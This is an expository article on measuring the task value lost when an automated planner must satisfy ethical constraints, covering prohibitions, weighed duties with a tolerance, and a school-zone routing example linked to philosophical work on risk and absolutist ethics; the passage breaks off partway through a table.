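# Value lost to ethical compliance under prohibitions, weighed duties and exemplar matching

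## How the cost of compliance is measured

An automated planner is a program that works out which actions a machine should take to complete a task, such as which roads a car should take to an office and how fast it should drive. Engineers sometimes also give the planner an ethical requirement, such as that the car must stay out of certain places or must not neglect its duties to pedestrians beyond some limit. This rules out some plans. If it rules out the fastest one, the car arrives later, and the extra travel time is the cost of compliance.

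The value lost to compliance depends on the task, how strict the requirement is and, less obviously, what form it takes. Comparing the forms requires a common measure, and the usual one comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions. It covers only the task, so it includes the minutes the car lost but not any good that came from the delay.

### Tasks, policies and value

The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. For a car, a state might be "on the county road, at normal speed, with few pedestrians about", and the actions are turning, speeding up, slowing down and cruising. The probabilities cover what the planner does not control, such as whether the next road is crowded. The reward for each step might be the negative of the time it takes. The process is called "Markov" because it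 assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

In symbols, $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for that action, and $d(s)$ is the chance of starting in $s$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, possibly by lot, so that $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The *task value* of a policy is the total reward one can expect it to collect from a given state onward, leaving ethics out:

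$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ \pi\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. It gives later rewards less weight and keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Under discounting, the size of a loss depends on how far the agent is from its goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent on a grid that earns 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. A policy that needs $n$ steps has value $\gamma^{n}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so the best policy is the shortest path. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a rule forces a detour of two extra steps, the value falls from 0.59 to 0.48 for an agent five steps from the goal, a loss of 0.11. For an agent twenty steps away, it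 falls from 0.122 to 0.098, a loss of 0.023. The detour removes 19% of the value in both cases, but the first loss is almost five times the second.

Without an ethical requirement, there is always one policy that does best from every state, as Agarwal and colleagues show. This is the *amoral optimum*, $\pi^*$, and $V^*(s)$ is its task value from state $s$. "Amoral" means only that the policy was not required to be ethical, and it may still behave ethically.

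### Occupancy and the linear program

The formula for value follows the machine through time. It is often handier to keep the accounts by place. The *occupancy* $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected, discounted number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

A visit on the first step counts as 1, a visit on the next as $\gamma$, and so on, so that all the occupancies of a policy add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Task value from the start is then just occupancy times reward, summed over states and actions. This turns planning into a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums:

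$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\ \ \text{for every } s'.$$

The constraint requires visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Without it, the program's solution could include visits to a high-value state without the transitions needed to reach it. Once a solver has found the best occupancies, dividing each $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in that state.

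The program's dual solves for the values of states instead of the occupancies. The occupancy version matters more for ethics because many moral requirements are about how often a machine does something, which occupancies measure.

### A moral test for the whole policy

Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, put an ethical requirement into this program in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020) and gave it three concrete forms in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021). Their scheme keeps the task and the ethics apart. The Markov decision process describes the task. A separate "ethical context" holds the moral information, such as a list of forbidden states or a table of penalties. A *moral principle* $\rho$ then takes a complete policy and returns a verdict, pass or fail. The planner solves

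$$\text{maximise } V^{\pi}\ \text{ subject to }\ \rho(\pi).$$

In practice this means adding one more constraint to the linear program. Svegliato and colleagues show how to rewrite a moral principle as a condition on occupancies, and where that condition is linear, as it is for all three of their forms, ordinary linear programming finds the best compliant policy. (Their papers print the objective without weighting rewards by the transition probabilities. The version above includes the weights, which the value of a policy requires.)

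An alternative is to write the ethics into the reward, for instance by penalising the car for speeding. The 2021 paper gives two reasons against this. Small changes to a reward function can cause large, unforeseen changes in behaviour, and a single reward puts minutes and moral wrongs on one scale without anyone having decided how many minutes a wrong is worth. Leaving the task reward unchanged also makes it possible to measure the value lost to compliance, because the values of the compliant policy and the amoral optimum are in the same units and one can be subtracted from the other. If the reward includes a penalty, part of any drop in value is the penalty itself.

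Ronald Arkin's earlier "ethical governor" (2008) checks actions one at a time, deciding whether the next one is required, permitted or prohibited. Svegliato and colleagues call this myopic because the governor considers only the immediate reaction. A planner that tests the whole policy can change course several roads before a problem, which may well lose less value than braking in front of it.

Each of the three forms of requirement simplifies a theory from moral philosophy. A *prohibition*, modelled on divine command theory, rules out any action with any chance of leading to a forbidden state. *Weighed duties*, modelled on W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, attach a numerical penalty to each neglect of a duty and require the expected total penalty to stay within a *tolerance*. *Exemplar matching*, modelled on virtue ethics, allows only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state.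 These encodings may miss nuances of the theories.

Sometimes the amoral optimum already passes the test, and compliance loses no value. When no policy passes, Svegliato and colleagues call the system *unrealizable*, and they advise the designers to reconsider its moral implications and perhaps, if that is safe, to change the model or the ethical context. The loss is undefined in this case, because there is no compliant policy whose value could be compared with $V^*$. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, regard this kind of failure as useful because it makes engineers ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution.

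### The price of morality

Between those extremes some policies pass, but the amoral optimum does not. Let $\pi^*_\rho$ be the best policy that passes. The *price of morality* is the largest gap between the two, over all states:

$$\psi=\lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho}-V^{*}\rVert_\infty=\max_{s}\,\big[V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)\big].$$

The gap is never negative, because no policy beats the amoral optimum from any state. A large gap does not mean the ethical requirement is wrong, because $\psi$ leaves out moral gains. If complying makes a car two minutes late to the office but saves a child's life, the loss is still two minutes. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) reports that in work combining ethics with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, the agent usually maximises some nonmoral reward under ethical constraints. The paper also describes a different design,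 in which ethical values have their own reward signals and the agent's individual objective is one of those values but never ranks first. Such an agent's rewards would include moral gains.

Nashed and colleagues considered the mean, the median and the sum of the gaps, but chose the maximum because it is conservative and because an aggregate can hide a badly affected state. If a rule adds 20 minutes in one state of a hundred-state model and nothing in the rest, the maximum is 20, the mean is 0.2 and the median is 0. A developer who looked only at the median would conclude that the rule added no time. The sum, also 20, reflects the delay, but it depends on how finely the model divides the states. If the model also recorded the colour of the nearest parked car, and this split the bad state into ten, the sum would become 200 although nothing about the drive had changed.

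Because $\psi$ is a maximum, it does not reflect how widespread the losses are, or whether things improve anywhere except in the worst state. If the rule added 20 minutes in all hundred states, $\psi$ would still be 20. Improvements in other states left $\psi$ unchanged in an experiment by Nashed and colleagues, in which two lanes of cars merged into one and each car lost a point for every time step until it got through. The ethical requirement was to choose actions that came within a tolerance of the best total outcome for the other cars. With a higher tolerance, the planner found policies that did better on the task, but the price of morality stayed the same because the same suboptimal action still set it.

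The *loss from the start* is the gap $V^*(s)-V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)$ averaged over starting states with the weights $d(s)$, or the gap at the starting state if there is only one. It can never exceed $\psi$, and it behaves more predictably than the maximum. Every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so loosening the limit can never lower the best value available from a given start. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this property in its analysis. Kakade and Langford (2002) point out in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that a start-weighted objective is insensitive to improvements at unlikely states. The loss from the start is likewise insensitive to damage there, whereas the maximum is too sensitive to it. For example, a rule that strands the car for hours on a road it takes once in ten thousand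 trips barely changes the average.

Taking the maximum over *all* states also raises a technical difficulty, which seems more serious than the others. The linear program finds the best policy from the given start. In a state that this policy never reaches, every occupancy is zero, so computing the car's action there means dividing zero by zero, which leaves the action undefined. Even without ethical constraints, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains, a policy that is optimal for one start need not take good actions in states it does not visit. Yet $\psi$ includes those states in its maximum. Unless someone specifies how the compliant policy behaves there, the reported loss could come from a street the car never enters.

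Limits on a total make this worse, because there may be no compliant policy that is best from every starting state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states, left and right. Staying on the left adds nothing. Moving to the right adds 1 to the reward but lowers a second score by 1, and each later step on the right adds 1 to both. The expected discounted total of the second score must not fall below zero. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is below one half, a machine that always starts on the left can never make up for the initial loss, so it has to stay there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, the gains from runs that start on the right offset the loss, and it may move. The best permitted action in the left state therefore depends on how likely the machine was to start in each state.

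*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses an example by Haviv (1996) in which the policy that is best from the start is no longer best from a state it later reaches. Rules that remove actions state by state do not cause this problem, provided every state keeps at least one action, because what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions. For weighed duties, though, the price of morality is well defined only when the starting point is stated.

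All of these measures, including the maximum, average over chance outcomes, because task value is an expectation. A car that loses two minutes on every trip has the same average loss as one that loses twenty minutes on one trip in ten. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) makes a similar point about moral violations. It compares four training methods on three dilemmas in Craftax, a game-like test environment, and concludes that mean violation rates alone cannot distinguish an agent that is ethical on average from one that is ethical in each episode.

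### Where the loss comes from

Whichever form the requirement takes, one identity breaks the loss from the start into parts. It needs a measure of how bad a single action is. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the amoral optimum from then on. The *gap* of the action is

$$\Delta(s,a)=V^{*}(s)-Q^{*}(s,a),$$

which *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025), in a version indexed by time step, calls the suboptimality gap. The best action in a state has a gap of zero, and every other action has a gap of zero or more. The identity is

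$$\text{loss from the start}=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the occupancy of the compliant policy. In words: count how often the compliant policy takes each action, multiply by how much worse that action is than the best one, and add up. If driving slowly past a crossing costs half a minute and the compliant car does so four times on an average trip, with no discounting, it loses two minutes.

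The proof sums the gaps of the compliant policy's actions from the start, weighting the gap at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. That gap is, on average, $V^*(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$, where $r_t$ is the reward. In the weighted sum, the $-\gamma V^*(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $+\gamma V^*(s_1)$ from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. This leaves $V^*(s_0)$ minus the discounted rewards the compliant policy collected, which is the loss.

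This is the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford, and restates it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Scaling conventions differ between papers. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) scales occupancies to add up to 1, so it multiplies the sum by $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) also scales the values down, which removes the factor. Both state the lemma for the gain of one policy over another. Using the amoral optimum as the reference policy and reversing the sign gives the loss.

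The gap of an action is calculated as if the machine behaves amorally afterwards, so the value lost to a later detour is counted only at the later decision. The occupancies are those of the compliant policy, so a terrible action in a state that the compliant car avoids adds nothing to the total, even if the amoral car often went there.

A requirement can therefore cause a large loss by forcing either one very bad action or a slightly bad one many times. In one of its arguments, *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2019) calculates a learning program's total shortfall in the same way, multiplying the expected number of times the program takes each action by that action's gap and adding the results. Since the occupancies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the identity also implies that the loss is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest gap among the actions the compliant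 policy uses. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, that is ten times the largest gap.

### Four routes past a school

This small invented example compares the three forms on equal terms. A driver must get from home to an office by one of four routes, some of which may pass through a protected school zone. The task value is the negative of the trip time in minutes. Each entry into the zone carries a penalty of 1, so a route's expected total penalty equals its expected number of entries.

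| Route | Minutes | Task value | Expected entries into the zone | Minutes lost against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 14 | −14 | 0.25 | 4 |
| C | 22 | −22 | 0 | 12 |
| D | 30 | −30 | 0 | 20 |

Route A is the amoral optimum. Routes C and D both avoid the zone entirely, but D takes eight minutes longer than C. An expected 0.25 entries on route B could mean that a diversion sends one car in four through the zone.

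The driver decides once, at home, and there is no discounting. The occupancy of a route is therefore the probability of choosing it, and the route's gap is the figure in the last column. Because the driver has a choice in only one state, the price of morality equals the loss from the start state.

Minutes are a safer unit here than percentages, because a percentage depends on what else the model counts. Svegliato and colleagues report the loss from compliance relative to the value of the amoral optimum, and on that scale route B's extra four minutes are a 40% loss. If the model also counted half an hour of loading the car before every trip, the same four minutes would be a 10% loss.

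## What follows formally when forbidden outcomes are ruled out

In the school example, a prohibition on entering the zone leaves the driver with routes C and D. Route A always passes the school and route B sometimes does, which is enough to exclude it. Divine command theory, on which Svegliato and colleagues modelled the prohibition, holds that an action is right or wrong according to whether a divine entity commands or forbids it. Their ethical context is a set $F$ of forbidden states and nothing more, and a policy $\pi$ passes if

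$$\rho_F(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S,\ f\in F}\big(T(s,\pi(s),f)=0\big).$$

The large wedge means "and", so the condition must hold for every state $s$ and every forbidden state $f$. A state is either in the set or not, with no degrees of membership.

### From the rule to the linear program

Written in occupancies, the rule of Svegliato and colleagues becomes

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0\quad\text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and } f.$$

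A product is zero only if one of its factors is. If an action has no chance of reaching $f$, the first factor is already zero and the condition adds no restriction. If it has any chance, its occupancy must be zero, so the policy never takes that action in that state. The constraint is the same whether that chance is 1 or one in a million. Before running the solver, a programmer could delete from each state the actions that might reach $f$.

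The prohibition also rules out some actions that look harmless. If every exit from a junction might lead into the school zone, all the occupancies at that junction are zero. Because visits must balance arrivals, the car must never reach the junction. Any turn that might lead there is therefore ruled out too, and the same reasoning applies to earlier turns. A checker that judged one action at a time, like Arkin's governor, would allow these turns.

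### Every state, or only the states the car visits

The formula applies to every state in the model, but the linear constraint has no effect in states the car never reaches. All the occupancies there are zero, so the constraint holds automatically.

This matters most when a forbidden state has no way out. Suppose the forbidden state is a crash, after which the car cannot move. Every action in that state leaves the car there with probability 1, so no policy can satisfy the formula, however carefully the car drives elsewhere, and under a literal reading the system is unrealizable. The linear program still finds a policy that never crashes, and what the car would do after a crash is irrelevant.

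The occupancy version therefore seems the more sensible reading, but it gives no protection if the car ends up somewhere the model did not predict, for example because a tow truck has moved it. A compromise is to require compliance in every state from which some compliant policy exists. This adds no loss from home, because under a prohibition one policy does best from all of those states at once. Whenever some policy satisfies the literal formula, both readings give the same loss from home, so they differ only in whether a loss is defined.

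### What sets the size of the loss

After removing the excluded actions, the solver selects the best one left. For a single decision, the loss is the smallest gap among the permitted actions. The driver can lose 12 minutes on route C or 20 on route D, so the loss is 12 minutes.

The loss depends on the road network, not on how bad it is to enter the zone. It would still be 12 minutes whether the zone contained a minefield or a large puddle. If roadworks closed route C, the loss would rise to 20 minutes, and if the town built a bypass that reached the office in 11 minutes without touching the zone, it would fall to 1. So the loss does not measure how serious the prohibition is.

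Adding forbidden states either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged, because a longer list is a stricter limit. In the driving tasks of Svegliato and colleagues, the loss rose each time they lengthened the list.

The value lost to several prohibitions together can differ from the sum of the losses each would cause alone. For example, a car might be able to cross a river by either of two equally quick bridges or by a slow ferry. Forbidding one bridge causes no delay, because the car can use the other, but forbidding both forces it to take the ferry. If two forbidden places lie along the same road, the second adds no delay, because the first has already closed the road. An engineer who tests prohibitions one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them causes any loss, and then find that the combination causes a large one.

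### A jump at zero

Let $p$ be the chance that a car on route B enters the zone. With the other routes unchanged, the driver's loss is

$$\text{loss}(p)=\begin{cases}12\text{ minutes} & \text{if } p>0,\\ 4\text{ minutes} & \text{if } p=0.\end{cases}$$

If better signs cut $p$ from 0.25 to 0.01, they prevent 96% of the entries, but the driver still loses 12 minutes. The loss falls to 4 minutes only when no diversions remain.

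No fixed rate of exchange between minutes and entries would produce this pattern. Taking C instead of B adds 8 minutes to the drive. That is 32 minutes for each expected entry avoided when $p$ is 0.25, 800 minutes when $p$ is 0.01, and about fifteen years when $p$ is one in a million. The loss changes gradually with travel times (if C took 23 minutes, the driver would lose 13), but not with the size of the risk.

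The result is therefore very sensitive to how the engineer builds the model. Suppose that the true chance of a diversion is one in ten thousand, and that an engineer estimates it from 500 recorded trips. There is a 95% chance that none of those trips includes a diversion, in which case the engineer enters zero, the planner takes route B, and the reported loss is 4 minutes. A more careful engineer might follow common statistical practice and give events missing from the records a small positive probability. The planner then takes route C, or finds no permitted route if every route gets such a probability. Svegliato and colleagues warn that the quality of an ethically compliant system depends on the accuracy of its model.

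How often the car must slow down also depends on when it learns whether a road is crowded. In the simulations, it learns this before choosing a speed. The stricter version of the prohibition forbids normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, which occurs with probability 0.2, so the car slows down only on crowded roads. If it had to choose a speed before looking, normal speed would carry a one-in-five chance of a forbidden state, and the car would have to drive slowly on every road.

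### Almost everything carries some risk

The planner can satisfy a prohibition because its model contains probabilities of exactly zero, which are hard to find outside a model. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this as a problem for absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of act no matter how much good they would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, illustrates the problem with promises. Anything a person does today might break a promise that they made years ago and have forgotten. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, and any chance of breaking one is too much, then every action is wrong. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the everyday example of making toast, which carries a risk, perhaps one in billions, that somebody else dies in a fire.

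If every action has a positive chance of reaching some forbidden state, the planner has no permitted action left and the system is unrealizable. This is the exact counterpart of what Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls the paralysis problem. Real planners avoid it because their designers leave remote possibilities out of the model, which means accepting some risk without stating how much.

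At the other extreme, a prohibition could rule out only actions that are certain to violate it. That would rule out route A, which always enters the zone, and the driver would lose 4 minutes on route B. But if one car in a thousand on route A missed the zone, the driver could take route A and lose nothing. As Huemer points out, hardly anything is certain, so such a prohibition would almost never apply.

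Some absolutists avoid the problem of uncertainty in a more principled way, by forbidding only *intended* harm. A bomber pilot may be unsure whether civilians will die but quite sure of not aiming at them. Huemer replies that there can still be uncertainty about who the target is. Suppose it is always wrong to harm an innocent person intentionally but sometimes right to harm an attacker. Someone who means to harm a particular person may not know whether that person is innocent or an attacker, and so needs to know how much doubt makes the harm wrong. The planner could not use this approach anyway, because its set $F$ contains places and speeds but no intentions.

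### Forbidding only risks above a threshold

The obvious fix is to forbid an action only if its chance of violating the rule exceeds some threshold $t$. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) describe this as a frequent suggestion. Their own machine-ethics system also has forbidden states, and they follow the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in thinking that a ban on any chance of a violation is too restrictive.

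With $t$ at 0.1, the driver may take route B when its chance of entry is 0.01 but not when it is 0.25. That seems right, but the jump has only moved from zero to 0.1. The driver loses 12 minutes when the chance is 0.101 and 4 minutes when it is 0.099.

The threshold of 0.1 also needs a justification. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be all right and a 28% chance strictly forbidden. He offers a way to derive the number from stochastic dominance. One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Choosing a dominated option looks irrational on almost any view. Tarsney's example is a man with a ticket to a big game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Breaking a promise is the worst possible outcome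 and keeping one is the best. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Let $q$ be the chance that he promised. His chance of getting a value of at least 20 is $q$ if he paints, since painting is worth that much only if he promised, and $1-q$ if he goes to the game. Painting therefore dominates exactly when $q$ is at least one half.

Tarsney admits this is lax for grave matters, since a judge should surely worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. Tarsney treats the result as a minimum standard that other principles might tighten.

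The argument is also difficult to apply to a planner. The man is unsure whether he has a duty, whereas the driver knows that the duty to stay out of the zone applies and is unsure only whether route B will break it. If staying out counts as the best possible outcome, route C achieves it for certain and route B only with probability $1-p$, so C dominates for any positive $p$ and the threshold is zero. If staying out is neutral, route B has a better chance than C of a quick and innocent trip, and C does not dominate until $p$ reaches 1. The argument therefore seems to produce the two extremes that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

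### Many small risks

The most serious objection is that permitted risks add up. If route B has a 1% chance of entry per trip and the threshold is 10%, each trip is well within the limit. But the chance of at least one entry is above 10% after eleven trips and reaches 92% after 250, roughly a working year.

Tarsney retells a more dramatic version from Jackson and Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. Killing a deliberate murderer is right, but killing an innocent person who is just skiing is absolutely wrong. For each skier, the chance of innocence is slightly below the threshold, so each shot is permissible. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so shooting both seems forbidden.

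A defender can judge each choice separately and refuse to add up the risks. Tarsney does this, even for a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet, because he holds that the marksman is still making two choices. But if the only available shot would hit both, the marksman has just one choice, and its risk is too high. He may therefore fire the double shot only if he could also have shot the skiers one at a time. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive and accepts it as a drawback of his view.

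Judging each step separately is counterintuitive, and it is a more serious problem for a planner, which searches for any plan the rule permits. Ten steps with a 2% risk each all pass a 5% threshold, but together they carry a risk of about 18%. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), which proposes absolute constraints as a safety measure for AI systems, describes the limiting case, in which an agent could replace one certain killing with a series of $n$ acts that each have a $1/n$ chance of killing. The verdict would also depend on whether the model's steps last a second or a minute, which has no moral significance.

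The alternative is to add up the risks and apply the threshold to the total. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials they will almost certainly convict somebody innocent, so the total exceeds the threshold and this rule would forbid the whole justice system. If each juror counts only their own past verdicts, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. Similarly, the commuting car could use route B ten times but would then have to switch to route C, losing 12 minutes instead of 4, although the road hadn't changed. If the risks from all the cars in a fleet were added together, eleven cars would exceed the allowance in a single morning.

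A different reply limits the risk to any one person. In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that constraints protect individuals, so the total risk across many people has no special standing. This helps with the courts, since each defendant's risk is small. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who has two ways to end a war, both of which would save many more lives than they take. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer randomly choose which of ten cities to destroy, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a limit of 10% per person, he may not shoot the man, but he may destroy the city because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%.

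### Rounding, ranking and bounded benefits

Barrington tries to keep absolute constraints without a threshold on probability. His agent calculates the expected violation of duty for each act, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number, and compares other benefits only when the rounded figures are equal. Because he rounds expectations and not probabilities, a small risk of killing a billion people does not round to zero just because the same risk of killing one person does. If the driver rounds expected entries to the nearest 0.2, route B counts as zero at 0.01 and is allowed, but at 0.25 it counts as 0.2 and loses to route C. Figures below 0.1 round to zero, so this rule has the same threshold of 0.1 as before, with the same jump. To stop an agent from splitting one big risk into many small ones, Barrington suggests rounding more finely after it has taken some risks. That probably works,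 but the car again has to change its route on the eleventh trip.

Lee-Stronach asks more generally which rules could satisfy all the reasonable demands at once. The demands include allowing some risks, forbidding others and treating the same acts alike whether one describes them singly or together. He proves that a rule with a fixed limit on the riskiness of an act, regardless of the alternatives, cannot satisfy them all, but he finds two kinds of rule that can.

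One of them ranks duty above everything else. It minimises the expected wrong and uses other benefits only to break ties. This removes the paralysis, because at least one option always has the lowest risk, but it does not limit the value lost. If the chance of entry were two in a million on route C and one in a million on route D, with A and B unchanged, the driver would have to take D and lose 20 minutes. Whenever a risk-free route exists, the loss is the same as under the original prohibition.

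The other approach caps the benefits. Each saved minute adds value, but the total never reaches the weight of a violation. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, also prefer this approach, because if lives were infinitely more important than trivial things, nothing trivial could justify any risk to a life, which they find untenable. Suppose one entry has a weight of 1, eight saved minutes are worth 0.03, and no amount of saved time is worth more than 0.1. The driver may then take route B at a risk of 0.01, but no time saving could justify a risk above 0.1. Kolker and colleagues warn that a limit which moves with the benefits may end up as an elaborate form of utilitarianism. The adding-up problem also seems to remain. A year of 250 trips brings 2.5 expected entries, but the time saved is worth at most 0.1, so the year of trips is ruled out although each trip is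 allowed. The driver could avoid this contradiction by counting the time already saved, but then whether today's trip is allowed would again depend on earlier trips.

Huemer concludes that the most straightforward solution is to give up infinite weights. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an action with finite weight $W$, a chance $p$ of that violation counts with weight $p\times W$. These risks can be added, so 250 trips that each carry a 0.01 chance of entry weigh the same as 2.5 certain entries. He lists Ross's theory of duties among the views that allow finite weights.

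## What follows formally when duties are traded within a tolerance

W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties, none of them absolute, including duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, show gratitude, help others and avoid harming them. Ross called these duties *prima facie*, meaning that each one holds unless a more pressing duty conflicts with it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should go, but not if it means driving past an injured cyclist. The promise still matters in that case, so they owe the friend an apology.

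### Penalties and a tolerance

The planner's version keeps the several duties and puts numbers on them. Svegliato and colleagues give the planner a set of duties $\Delta$, a penalty function $\phi$ and a tolerance $\tau$. The number $\phi(\delta,s)$ is the penalty for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$, and $\Delta_s$ is the set of duties that the car neglects by being in that state. The expected total penalty of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onward is

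$$J^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\Big[\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')+J^{\pi}(s')\Big],$$

and the policy passes if

$$\rho_\Delta(\pi):\quad \sum_{s}d(s)\,J^{\pi}(s)\le\tau.$$

In their driving model, the car has two duties. It neglects "smooth operation" by driving at low speed when there are few pedestrians, and "careful operation" by driving at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Neglecting careful operation has the higher penalty, and both penalties vary with the pedestrian traffic.

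Since every penalty is positive, the total can be zero only if the policy never risks neglecting a duty. A tolerance of zero therefore prohibits every state in which the car neglects a duty, whatever the sizes of the penalties. When the tolerance is above zero, the sizes matter, but only relative to the tolerance. Doubling the tolerance and all the penalties leaves exactly the same policies permitted, so a tolerance of 3 cannot be interpreted without knowing the penalties.

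### Later neglect counts for less

The formula for $J^\pi$ contains no discount factor. The constraint that Svegliato and colleagues add to the linear program is

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\tau,\qquad c(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s'),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the expected penalty of a single action. The occupancies $\mu$ are discounted, so this is a different total. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a neglect that comes ten steps into the trip counts for only 0.35 of its penalty. A car that neglected a duty with a penalty of 1 at every step, forever, would have an infinite total under the definition but a total of 10 in the program, so with a tolerance of 10 it would pass.

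This discount has no obvious moral justification. Entering a school zone late in the trip is no better than entering it early, yet a planner that discounts penalties can meet a tight limit by neglecting the duty later. The difference is small for short trips with $\gamma$ close to 1, and the planner can leave out discounting if the task is sure to end. Discounting time and penalties at different rates makes the problem harder. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that there are then optimal policies that follow a fixed rule from some step onward. Before that step, the choice of action may depend on the elapsed time as well as the state.

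The derivation below treats time and penalties alike. The school example has only one decision and no discounting, so the two totals are equal.

### The shape of the loss curve

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, an agent maximises one total while keeping others within limits. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) characterises the occupancies that policies can achieve and uses them to reduce the problem to a linear program. The shape of the loss follows from that reduction.

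Let $C(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total penalty and $L(\pi)$ its loss from the start. Each policy is a point with its penalty on the horizontal axis and its loss on the vertical axis. Any weighted average of two policies' occupancies also satisfies the program's balance constraints, because these are linear in the occupancies, so it is the occupancy of some third policy. The penalty and the loss are linear in the occupancies too, so the third policy lies on the line segment between the first two.

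A finite model has only finitely many policies that always choose the same action in a given state. Averaging them fills in a polygon whose corners are some of those policies. For a given tolerance, the smallest possible loss $L(\tau)$ lies on the lower left edge of this polygon. The loss is therefore a convex, piecewise linear function of the tolerance that falls until it reaches zero and stays there, so each extra unit of tolerance saves at most as much time as the one before.

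The steepness of a segment is the *shadow price*, the task value gained per unit of extra tolerance. It also appears in the dual form of the problem,

$$L(\tau)=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[L(\pi)+\lambda\,(C(\pi)-\tau)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is a charge for each unit of penalty above the tolerance. The charge that achieves the maximum is the shadow price. Some solvers look for it directly. *A Gradient-Aware Search Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), written with wireless networks in mind, exploits the straight segments to find it and reports faster convergence than binary search or ordinary linear programming. Shwartz and Altman (1991) use a generic linear program to study more generally how the best value and the best policy respond to changes in a problem's parameters.

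This argument covers only the loss measured from the start state. The price of morality is also a falling convex curve in $\tau$ if the planner solves the problem again in every state with a fresh tolerance of $\tau$, because the maximum of several falling convex curves is itself falling and convex. If the car uses one policy everywhere, the price of morality is not guaranteed to have this shape.

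### The school example at five tolerances

The four routes, written as points (expected entries, minutes lost), are A (1, 0), B (0.25, 4), C (0, 12) and D (0, 20). Route D can be ignored because C also has zero expected entries and loses less time.

| Tolerance | Best policy | Minutes lost | Minutes lost if the planner may not randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | B with probability 0.4, otherwise C | 8.8 | 12 |
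| 0.25 | B | 4 | 4 |
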